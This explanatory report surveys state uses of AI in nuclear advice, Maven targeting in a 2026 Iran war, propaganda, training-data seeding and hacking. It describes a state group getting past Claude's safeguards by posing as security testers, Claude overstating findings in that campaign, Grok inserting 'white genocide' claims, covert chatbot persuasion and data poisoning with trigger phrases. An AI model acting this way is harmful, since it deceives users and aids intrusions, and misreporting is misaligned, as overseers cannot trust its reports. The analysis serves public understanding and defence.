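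Pledges of human control over nuclear weapons differ in how far they might cover advice from AI. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". A president who reads an AI-written assessment and then gives the order has kept that promise. The US pledge, which the Trump administration repeated in May 2026, goes further by requiring a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions. That could cover advice, but an officer who forwards an AI summary might satisfy it. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, finds little clarity about what states mean by human control.

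The pledges therefore make it unlikely that a language model will launch a nuclear weapon, but they do little to stop a model from shaping what a leader believes. That influence would be strongest when a leader has minutes to decide and no time for a second opinion, and GPT-5.2's behaviour under deadlines is a reason for concern about such situations. The pledges of democracies and autocracies are equally hard to check, because outsiders cannot inspect the software in command centres in either Washington or Beijing.

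### Advice that might prevent a war

Misjudgement brought the world close to nuclear war before language models existed. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system showed five American missiles approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would involve many more missiles and reported a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had probably triggered the warning.

AI could help with alarms like this one. SIPRI accepts that it can improve strategic warning, though it also adds risks. *Artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons* (Lin, 2025) lists stronger human oversight among AI's possible benefits.

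Suppose a warning system raises one false alarm a year, and the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 a year. If a separate AI check dismissed 99% of false alarms and only 1% of real attacks, about one false alarm a century would reach the leader. But about 91% of the alarms that passed both systems would still be false, and a leader who heard that two systems agreed might trust an alarm far too much. If both systems used the same faulty sensor, the second would add almost nothing.

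AI might also help leaders understand an opponent, but the models in Payne's games made errors when forecasting the other side's next move. The average error ranged from 85 to 149 points across the models, on a scale that ran up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The worst errors came when an opponent changed its behaviour near a deadline. In one game, Claude was close to victory and treated GPT-5.2's restraint as weakness, but GPT-5.2 then threatened an all-out nuclear attack and won. Gemini identified the possibility that an opponent's repeated bluffs hid a real strike, but still predicted that no strike would come.

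Such forecasts could be useful in the early weeks of a dispute, when officials have time to question them. Their record is worst when a mistake would do the most harm. A government could reduce the danger by running several versions of the same question many times on different models and showing leaders how much the answers vary.

### Target selection in the war with Iran

Militaries already use AI to choose targets in war. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, US officers relied on the Maven Smart System, software built by the data company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) and *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describe how the system works.

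Maven gathers satellite images, drone video, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data on a single map. In 2024 Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with yellow boxes, and analysts check the labels. For a chosen target, the software suggests aircraft or missiles and compares them by time, distance and fuel. An officer picks one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result.

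Defense One (2026) explained that Claude, whose military uses Anthropic had tried to limit, is one part of Maven. Early reports had given the mistaken impression that Claude was running the campaign. Officers can use Claude to ask questions about the data in ordinary language, and together with the rest of Maven it can list targets by type, rank them by importance and draw up new lists after damage reports come in.

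US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven, according to CSIS. After three weeks the pace settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. In US exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 staff from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

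Not all of that speed came from Maven. Planners can prepare target lists years before a war, and at least some of the sites struck on the first day had been in US databases for a long time. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how well Maven performed.

Officers are supposed to review every target before a strike. If 20 reviewers are on duty at all times, each target can get up to almost five hours of one reviewer's time at 100 targets a day, but only 29 minutes at 1,000. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, warned that approval could become "a mere formality" if people simply trust the machine, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

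Human review matters because the software makes many mistakes. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. CSIS believes that Maven has improved dramatically since its early exercises, so these figures may be out of date, but they still illustrate the risk of rushing the review. At 60% accuracy, 400 of 1,000 labels would be wrong. Reviewers who caught 95% of those errors would miss 20, but if haste cut the share they caught to 80%, they would miss 80.

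Israel's war in Gaza offers a more troubling example of human review. In April 2024, the magazine +972 cited Israeli intelligence officers who said that some of them had spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant. The Israeli military disputed the account and said that its systems were only tools for analysts. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, warns that militaries could similarly give up human consideration for speed as these tools become routine.

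### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to 175, including at least 123 children. Many people immediately blamed AI. By 11 March, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) described a preliminary US finding of a "targeting error", and officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Semafor's sources agreed in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

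In September, Bloomberg gave a fuller account, based on an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, relays the review's findings, but its headline overstates the evidence. The investigators found several failures, and only one involved AI.

The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and US databases still listed the site as military. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed painted walls and a football pitch. An analyst had noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database.

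The Pentagon had also cut about 90% of the staff whose job was to prevent civilian deaths. At Central Command, only one member of a team of ten remained, and nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the programme these staff worked for began in 2022 and called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, and that the Trump administration ended it in 2025.

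Maven cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected it to flag outdated information, but it did not. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

Outdated data can lead to civilian deaths even when no AI is involved. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, which the United States blamed on outdated maps and databases. An article in Lawfare likewise faults the Defense Department's choices over Minab, whether or not AI had a part in the strike. But those choices included how to use Maven. The faster software left less time to raise doubts, and some of the staff treated it as a safeguard, though it was never built as one. AI therefore probably contributed to the deaths in Minab through its effect on the people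 who used it, even though it did not invent the target.

AI might also have saved the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a proposal to compare target lists automatically with public services such as Google Maps and have a person review anything odd. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that looks for reasons to disqualify a target. Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its AI checks of intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

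Democracy's restraints only partly worked. Journalists uncovered the failures, and more than 120 Democratic members of Congress demanded answers from the defence secretary. But President Trump at first blamed Iran, and by September the US military had still not officially accepted responsibility. Egypt Independent reports that, according to lawmakers, the investigating officer delivered a first version of the report in April and that Central Command has held it since.

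### Longer, wider or shorter wars

Officers value speed because it can stop an enemy from recovering. Suppose a country has 3,000 military sites and rebuilds 50 a day. An attacker that destroys 100 a day needs 60 days and 6,000 strikes to destroy them all, while one that destroys 1,000 a day needs just over three days and about 3,200 strikes. If 1% of strikes hit the wrong place, that is 60 mistakes in the slow campaign and 32 in the fast one. On these assumptions, faster targeting shortens the war and spares civilians.

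The conclusion depends on the war ending when the list runs out. If the enemy's government refuses to give in, the attacker can add factories, offices and bridges to the list. Over 13,000 strikes, the same error rate produces 130 mistakes. The number of targets staff could prepare in a day used to limit such lists. Once software removes that limit, the main limits left are the supply of missiles and the judgement of leaders.

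The war in Iran gives little support to the hope that faster targeting will make wars shorter. More than 1,000 strikes on the first day did not end the fighting, and five weeks later the count had passed 13,000, including about 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base. This is some evidence that fast targeting can widen a war, but nobody knows how many of those sites the United States would have attacked without Maven. A quick military success also doesn't resolve the political conflict. American troops reached Baghdad within three weeks in 2003, before any of this software existed, and fought in Iraq for years afterwards.

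The promise of a short war may also tempt leaders to attack weak countries. The same method would be far more dangerous against a nuclear-armed country. The White House counted more than 2,000 command-and-control targets among those struck in Iran. Some states may use the same radars and communications for conventional and nuclear forces. In 1982 the political scientist Barry Posen warned that conventional attacks on such systems could make a government fear for its nuclear weapons and push it to use them first. A thousand strikes in a day would leave such a government very little time to work out whether the attacker meant to disarm it. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the war there could not test this danger.

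Armed groups can also use AI to pick targets, and they can get commercial satellite images. But they lack the missiles and aircraft needed to strike 1,000 targets. Maven increases the effect of the firepower its user already has, so AI targeting increases the scale of violence by states more than by anyone else. A terrorist group, however, is unlikely to have a lawyer or officer whose job is to remove a school from the target list.

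### Weapons that act without a human decision

With Maven, an officer still gives the order to strike, so the Iran campaign is evidence about hurried human decisions, not about weapons that fire without one. Weapons that can fire by themselves are much older than modern AI. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries, which worked largely automatically, shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three crew members. In both cases, people were supervising the batteries but had very little time to intervene.

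Automatic systems on both sides could make such an accident spread. The defence analyst Paul Scharre has warned of a "flash war", by analogy with the flash crash of May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. A stock exchange can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but no comparable authority oversees two hostile armies, so each would have to build pauses into its own systems and trust the other to do the same.

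Automatic targeting still fails often, which gives armies a practical reason to keep people involved. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that it reaches less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. This reason will weaken as the software improves. Jamming also gives armies a reason to use autonomous drones, since a drone that loses contact with its pilot can finish its attack only if it can act alone.

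Nuclear deterrence also creates a temptation to automate. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which found that a nuclear threat may be more believable when an automated system would carry it out, because a frightened leader cannot call it off. The Soviet Union came close to building such a system in the 1980s. Its Perimeter network could pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership, but by most accounts the designers left the final step to a few officers in a bunker.

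## State propaganda made or spread with AI

Governments can also use AI to change what people believe, which is much cheaper than fighting them. An influence operation works only if someone makes the content, people see it, and it changes what they think or do. So a propaganda office gains almost nothing by publishing ten times as many articles if the same few hundred people read them.

### Making more content

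Russia's best-known propaganda operation did not need generative AI. During the 2016 US election, the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, had a team of 400 that published almost 1,000 items a week at its height, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. That is about two and a half items per person a week, although the staff also ran fake accounts. A language model can write 1,000 short posts in about an hour.

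The clearest evidence of what AI adds in practice comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University exposed it as part of a Russian operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined 22,889 of its articles from April to November 2023, comparing those from before and after 20 September, when the site began using OpenAI's GPT-3. Before the change, the operators copied stories word for word, mostly from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state channel RT. Afterwards they used GPT-3 to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media with a slant. The published text sometimes contained traces of the model's instructions, including a note that one article favoured Republicans and Donald Trump.

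Daily output rose to 2.4 times that of the site's more active earlier period, and the articles covered a wider range of topics. The researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the change and ten published after it. Both sets moved readers towards their main claims by similar amounts, and readers found the site equally credible. AI therefore gave the operation more content of about the same quality, though Wack and colleagues could not rule out that other changes inside the operation also raised its output.

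Most of this content was ordinary news that made DC Weekly look genuine. The site's real purpose was to launch invented stories, more than a dozen in all and largely about corruption in Ukraine. One false story, that President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, reached tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress. The story's success depended on a well-chosen lie and on prominent people willing to repeat it, neither of which requires a large volume of text.

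An earlier experiment suggested that AI-written propaganda can be almost as persuasive as propaganda written by people. Stanford HAI's *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* describes how Josh Goldstein and colleagues (2024) took six articles from covert campaigns that probably came from Russia or Iran, had GPT-3, a model now several generations old, write its own versions, and tested both on 8,221 Americans. About 24% of people who had read no article agreed with the articles' claims, compared with 47% of those who read the originals and 44% of those who read GPT-3's versions.

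Cheaper writing helps small actors more than governments, which could already afford large propaganda campaigns. US prosecutors said the wider Russian project had a budget of more than $1.25 million a month by September 2016, more than a lone activist could afford. C. Shawn Eib of Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, told Axios for *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that AI had lowered costs enough for many more firms to start selling disinformation services. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one person in rural Bangladesh who used a program named "fake_news_3.py" to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories supporting the Awami League, which had lost power.

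### Finding an audience

Some firms say AI also lets them choose whom to influence. In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University obtained nearly 400 pages of internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded in 2010 by an institute affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In the documents, GoLaxy claims that its "Smart Propaganda System" can target individual social media users on behalf of the Chinese government, according to a New York Times article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) concluded that the company had "apparently" run campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

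Benson and Goldstein (2026) note in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* that GoLaxy also claims to have worked for Chinese intelligence and the military. But Defense One (2025) found no public confirmation that the government directly controls the firm. A contractor has reason to impress its clients, so the firm's papers are better evidence of what it wants to sell than of how many people it has reached.

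AI companies have better information about audiences because they trace what banned users published. They grade campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content that stays in one community on one platform, to Category Six. The scale measures how far content spreads, not whether anyone believed it. The table combines Anthropic's cases with those in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

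| Operation | Who ran it | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Radio propaganda in the Central African Republic | Russian state operators | Four |
| "Soft war" campaigns in several languages | Iranian state propaganda bodies | Three |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood and UN critics | An operator linked to United Arab Emirates officials | Three |
| Fake research institute with a "sovereignty index" | Operators in Russia; link to the state unclear | Low Three |
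| Posts about US data centres and tariffs | A Chinese government contractor, and users probably linked to China's public security system | One |
| False news for Awami League supporters | One person in Bangladesh | Three |
| About 70 fake news sites in some 20 languages | A French advertising agency | Two |
| Fake accounts and voter profiles in Malaysia | A Turkish technology company | Two |
| Impersonation of an Iranian activist | An exiled opposition movement | Two |
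| Batches of political posts in Kenya | A marketer | One |

All three state campaigns that Anthropic graded reached at least Category Three, compared with one of its five private campaigns. But the Chinese posts did no better than the Kenyan ones, and ten cases are far too few to establish a ranking.

In the operation with the highest grade, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write scripts for Radio Lengo Songo, a station in Bangui that Russia's Wagner mercenary group had set up in 2017. The scripts praised Russia and attacked France. Anthropic also caught people preparing material for the state outlets Sputnik and RT, and some of that material went on air. Across all its cases, Anthropic found that content reached the widest genuine audiences when state media distributed it, while most other content drew little or no real engagement. This suggests that a state's main advantage at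 this stage is the broadcasters it already has.

These cases leave out anyone the companies did not catch, such as propaganda units that run open-weight models themselves. OpenAI says that one Chinese programme emphasises such models. OpenAI also had a stake in its Chinese cases, because the accounts posted attacks on the data centres it needs and a related network spread false claims about its users' data. Its finding that hardly anyone engaged with the posts is more convincing because a dramatic threat would have suited it better.

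Democracies run covert campaigns too. In 2022 the research firm Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory described fake accounts that promoted American views in the Middle East and Central Asia, some with computer-generated faces. Most of their posts got no more than a handful of likes. Meta later linked a similar network to people associated with the US military. In 2024 OpenAI banned accounts run by the Israeli firm STOIC, and the New York Times reported that Israel's diaspora ministry had paid for the firm's campaign aimed at American lawmakers. In 2025 the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto reported that more than 50 fake accounts had urged Iranians to revolt, partly with AI-generated video. It judged that the most likely source was an Israeli government agency or a contractor working under close supervision. Hiding their role seems to make it hard for governments of any kind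 to build a following.

### Feeding false stories to chatbots

A propagandist with few readers can try to influence the chatbots that other people use. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, reposts Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. It published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to an AI Incident Database text by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Yet The Decoder reported that one of the network's sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. This mismatch is one reason researchers suspect the network of writing for large language models (LLMs), a tactic they call LLM grooming.

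If a chatbot repeats a false story from a Pravda page it found in a web search, its developer can block the site. If the page was in the text used to train the model, the developer may have to retrain the model to remove the story.

In early 2025, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in about 34% of their answers and debunked them in 48%, according to Gizmodo's *Russia Is Grooming Global AI Models to Cite Propaganda Sources*. A second audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 prompts to four chatbots several times from Britain and Switzerland. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a falsehood, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while disputing the claim or calling it unverified.

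The second group of researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for choosing obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for not distinguishing answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as false. They found that chatbots cited Pravda almost only in reply to very specific questions that reputable outlets had not covered. They think these gaps, which they call data voids, explain the citations better than successful grooming does. But their test was small, used only English, and took place on a single day.

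The two explanations are compatible. Someone who invents a secret laboratory and publishes 500 articles about it creates both the topic and the void. Lawfare likewise describes some chatbot errors as side effects of widely laundered stories and others as results of deliberate seeding.

How often a chatbot repeats planted stories depends more on how often people ask about them than on which audit is right. If a chatbot answers a billion questions a day and one in a million concerns a planted story, it gets 1,000 such questions. It would repeat the story 50 times a day at the lower rate and about 340 times at the higher one. Either number is tiny for a country, though the people asking may have just seen the rumour and want to check it.

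Propaganda in AI training data could become the bigger problem. Common Crawl is a public web archive that many AI developers train on. It held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington. When DFRLab gave an older Meta model the first sentence of a 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed the article almost word for word.

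Other campaigns failed this test. The archive had nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Russia's Doppelgänger operation, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them. A Chinese network had built many of its pages in a way that kept the archive from capturing their content. DFRLab warns that as few as 250 malicious documents can compromise a model, but the experiment behind that number taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is very different from changing their account of a war. Each release of the archive has about two billion pages, so 40,000 pages would be one in 50,000. Such pages are most likely to matter on subjects that few other pages mention.

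### Changing minds

Once a conversation starts, AI can be more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in typed chats with people in Britain. The chats covered ten policy questions and lasted a median of 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics, had paid time to prepare and competed for cash prizes. The AI models still moved opinion 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale.

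In a separate test, the researchers gave each participant £1 and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with an AI model raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they give. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and only matched the debaters, who by then had received coaching. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and participants could barely tell them apart, which would help a propagandist. But among participants the researchers questioned again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

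Unlike most people a government targets, those participants had agreed to talk. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*) tested something closer to ordinary use. They built their own chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. Then, for eight weeks, some participants used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Others used a normal version and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

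Eight weeks of covert argument moved support by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The plausible range for the covert effect was −1.6 to 3.7 points, so it could be zero, although a more sensitive measure did detect a small effect. In the covert group, 40% never came across the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. The rest usually saw only a sentence or two. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

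The effect on a whole population is the share of people reached multiplied by the average shift among them.

| Share of the public reached | Covert argument (1 point) | One open conversation (21 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 points | about 1 point |
| 50% | 0.5 points | about 10 points |

In a country with 50 million adults, 5% is 2.5 million people. If that many were reached, covert argument would change about 25,000 minds, or 0.05% of all adults, and open conversation about 525,000, or roughly 1%. In 2016 Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than a point each. A shift of one point could decide an election that close, but a shift of 0.05 points would not have changed the result in any of the three states.

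The larger figure is close to an upper limit. It assumes that a government could get 2.5 million foreigners to debate with its chatbot for 14 minutes each, or more than 580,000 hours in total. Many Americans also have no firm opinion on basic income, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on divisive issues and in major elections. If the effect faded as fast as it did in Britain, a one-point effect would shrink to about 0.15 points within months. A campaign would therefore have to hold its conversations shortly before the vote, when the other side is campaigning hardest.

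Sceptics have long argued that audiences limit the influence of propaganda more than its supply does. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users and checked which accounts they had followed in 2016. 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposure to the Internet Research Agency's posts, and those who saw the most were already strong Republicans. The researchers found no measurable link between seeing the posts and changes in attitudes or voting. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay doubt that a larger supply of false content from AI will make much difference, because such content was plentiful before chatbots and most people paid it little attention.

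Current habits favour the sceptics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, five weeks before the US midterm elections. About 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for advice on how to vote. Chatbots might still prove more persuasive than the posts of 2016, because people scrolled past those posts, whereas a chatbot answers each person's objections. No government could previously afford millions of such exchanges. The Twitter study also covered a single platform and could not exclude small effects.

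A stronger reply is that some propaganda needs to persuade only a few people. The operator linked to the United Arab Emirates wrote testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither should mention the country, and compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament. Public opinion surveys would not detect any effect on so few people. But Anthropic could not confirm that the material influenced anyone, and a lobbying firm could do much the same for a private client.

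### Parties, companies, fraudsters and content farms

Unlike foreign governments, political parties can approach voters without hiding who they are. They have volunteers, phone numbers and supporters who want to hear from them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that campaigns reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. *Generative Propaganda*, an interview study that shares its title with the work on DC Weekly, found that political content creators in India often made their use of AI obvious and aimed to persuade people more than to deceive them. If open conversations are as persuasive as the experiments suggest, domestic campaigns are the most likely to hold them.

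Propaganda that favours a ruling party can be hard to classify as state or private. One user of the Malaysian platform asked for a million artificial views for the sitting prime minister's account, and the Kenyan posts praised a government minister. Anthropic could not establish whether officials had ordered the views or the posts.

AI companies may have the best access of all. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. If half of a country's adults used one chatbot and its owner quietly made it argue against a policy, the shift would be half a point by the table's figures, ten times what a foreign government would get by covertly reaching 5%. The owner would risk losing customers, as the behaviour of Velez's participants suggests, and outsiders could find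 the bias by testing the chatbot's answers. A government that could secretly give the owner orders would have the same access.

Fraudsters can profit from success rates that would be useless to a propagandist. If a fraudster sends a million messages, fools one recipient in 10,000 and takes $5,000 from each victim, the fraud brings in $500,000. A government that sent as many messages with the same success rate would change 100 minds. Americans reported losing about $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, including fraud that didn't involve AI. Nobody has a comparable figure for foreign propaganda because its harm is so hard to detect.

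Content farms, which publish whatever attracts clicks and advertising money, have sometimes reached more people than state propaganda campaigns. An internal Facebook report from 2019, later published by MIT Technology Review, estimated that troll farms were reaching 140 million Americans a month. Many of them operated for profit from Kosovo and North Macedonia. Russia's Internet Research Agency reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users over its whole campaign. Such reach depends mostly on how a platform ranks posts, and AI has not changed that. The French agency in Anthropic's report published at least 8,913 articles, and most of those Anthropic identified drew little response.

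States do not have a clear lead over everyone else in foreign influence. AI has made their propaganda cheaper and more varied, and their broadcasters give them an audience in some countries. There is little evidence so far that this propaganda has changed many minds.

### Propaganda aimed at a state's own citizens

A government has far more power over opinion at home, because it can remove competing information as well as add its own. The political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts estimated in 2017 that the Chinese government fabricated about 448 million social media comments a year. Most praised the country or changed the subject, and few argued with critics. Language models could write nearly all such comments.

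AI can also help states find their critics. Anthropic found that a Chinese unit that monitors religious affairs had shrunk from many teams of analysts to one office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. This kind of repression needs fewer willing people, and it makes propaganda more effective by frightening those who would contradict it.

State control of the media also affects AI models, even without a plan to influence them. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this effect through training data in six studies. Commercial models described China's leaders and institutions more favourably when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English. The tests date from 2023 and 2024, but a co-author, Solomon Messing, has since found that newer models complete phrases from state media more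 often than the older ones did.

The effect is strongest where a language has few independent sources. State media make up as much as 17.8% of all web text in Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that state-controlled outlets received 16.7% of AI systems' citations to a country's own news outlets when the question was in the national language, and 6.0% when it was in English.

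Laws against dissent also tilt training data toward the state's view. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a European model, argues that Russian-language web pages on subjects such as gay rights mostly give the state's view because Russia punishes people for publishing others. The model's developers filter Russian text for that reason. A content farm could not produce this effect because it cannot silence other writers. However, these studies measure what models write, and nobody has yet shown how much the answers change what citizens believe.

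Since 2023 China has also required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The American experiment may therefore understate the effect of a biased chatbot there. Participants who sensed the bias became less keen on the product, but in China every licensed alternative follows the same rules. People can use foreign chatbots if they get round the blocks, though many may not bother. In an experiment by Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019), about half of the Beijing students who received free tools to bypass censorship did not use them. When the researchers encouraged students to read foreign news, many kept doing so and became more critical of their government.

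Democratic governments have some tools too, but weaker ones. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only AI models that meet the administration's standard of ideological neutrality. A company that wants government contracts might adjust the model it sells to everyone, and a later president could define neutrality differently. Americans can still switch to another chatbot, read a newspaper that criticizes the government or vote for the opposition. Axios reported that the Trump administration has also cut the offices at the FBI, the State Department and the national cybersecurity agency that shared information about foreign influence operations with companies. The public now depends more on AI companies and outside researchers to expose such campaigns as a result.

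## Hacking with AI by states and by criminals

Unlike propaganda, which does harm only if people believe it, hacking needs only a weakness in a computer system. The fifth premise is that AI makes state hacking more damaging. Testing it requires separating espionage, theft and sabotage, which news reports all call "cyberattacks". Spies copy secrets and try to stay unnoticed. Thieves take money, or data that they can sell or hold to ransom. Saboteurs damage or disable systems. Sabotage by a state is cyberwarfare, but gangs also commit sabotage, usually to make the victim pay.

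One break-in can serve several of these aims. An intruder who can read a power company's network can often switch off parts of it too, so the company may not know what the intruder wants. But the harm depends greatly on the aim. If AI tripled the number of state break-ins and all of them were for spying, states would steal many more secrets from governments and companies without cutting off anyone's electricity.

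### Two attacks from before AI agents

In June 2017 Russian military intelligence hid a destructive program called NotPetya in an update to Ukrainian tax software. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but paying the ransom did not restore the files. It spread by itself to companies in dozens of countries, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck, partly by using a hacking tool leaked from the US National Security Agency. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion.

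The Colonial Pipeline attack of 2021 shows what a gang could do without AI. DarkSide got into the company's network with a single password for an old remote-access account. The company then shut down the pipeline for about five days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, roughly half of which US authorities later recovered.

Criminals have since come closer to matching the damage from NotPetya. In 2025 an attack claimed by a criminal group stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for weeks. The company reported about £196 million in direct costs, according to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated that the attack cost the whole economy £1.9 billion, or about a quarter of the damage from NotPetya.

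### The Chinese campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that somebody was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) blames a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group tried to spy on about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful break-ins.

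Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. It mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested attack code, tried out stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. People chose the targets and built the software that divided the work among many copies of Claude. After that they stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each operation to make decisions such as whether to start the actual attack or use stolen passwords, and which data to take. They got past Claude's safeguards by posing as security testers.

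In one example, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the result. At that ratio, one person could in principle supervise about 20 such tasks at once, so the group mainly saved on skilled staff. Claude's errors reduced the saving because people had to check its results. It often overstated its findings, reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret.

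The group relied mostly on free hacking tools and wrote software to connect them to Claude, which a competent gang could also do. The campaign is therefore good evidence that AI helps states spy, but gives little reason to think only states can work this way.

Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, criticised Anthropic's lack of technical evidence. A company that exposes a hacking campaign usually publishes the internet addresses and file names the attackers used, so that others can search their own networks for them. Anthropic published none and named no victims, so outsiders could not check the link to China or how much of the work Claude did. A day after publication, Anthropic also corrected the rate at which Claude had made requests, from thousands per second to often several per second.

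Anthropic had something to gain from making Claude look powerful, and it recommended AI for defence in the same report. But admitting that spies had misused its product was embarrassing. Other companies and several governments have since described similar attacks run by AI agents. These reports make the general account more believable, though they do not confirm the details.

### Vapor Panda and Artex

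Many of the later attacks used Artex, a free program for penetration testing, in which security staff attack their own organisation's systems to find weak points. Artex uses a team of AI agents to do this. Its developer released it in July 2026, and attackers were using it within weeks, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026).

The largest known state campaign with Artex began on 17 October. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) attributes it to Vapor Panda, a Chinese state group that the American security company has followed since 2021. In 11 days the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries (Zorz, *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*, 2026). The targets included foreign ministries, the offices of a European president and prime minister,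 telephone companies, and 19 American organisations in fields such as medicines, semiconductors, defence and nuclear technology (The Hacker News, *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide*, 2026).

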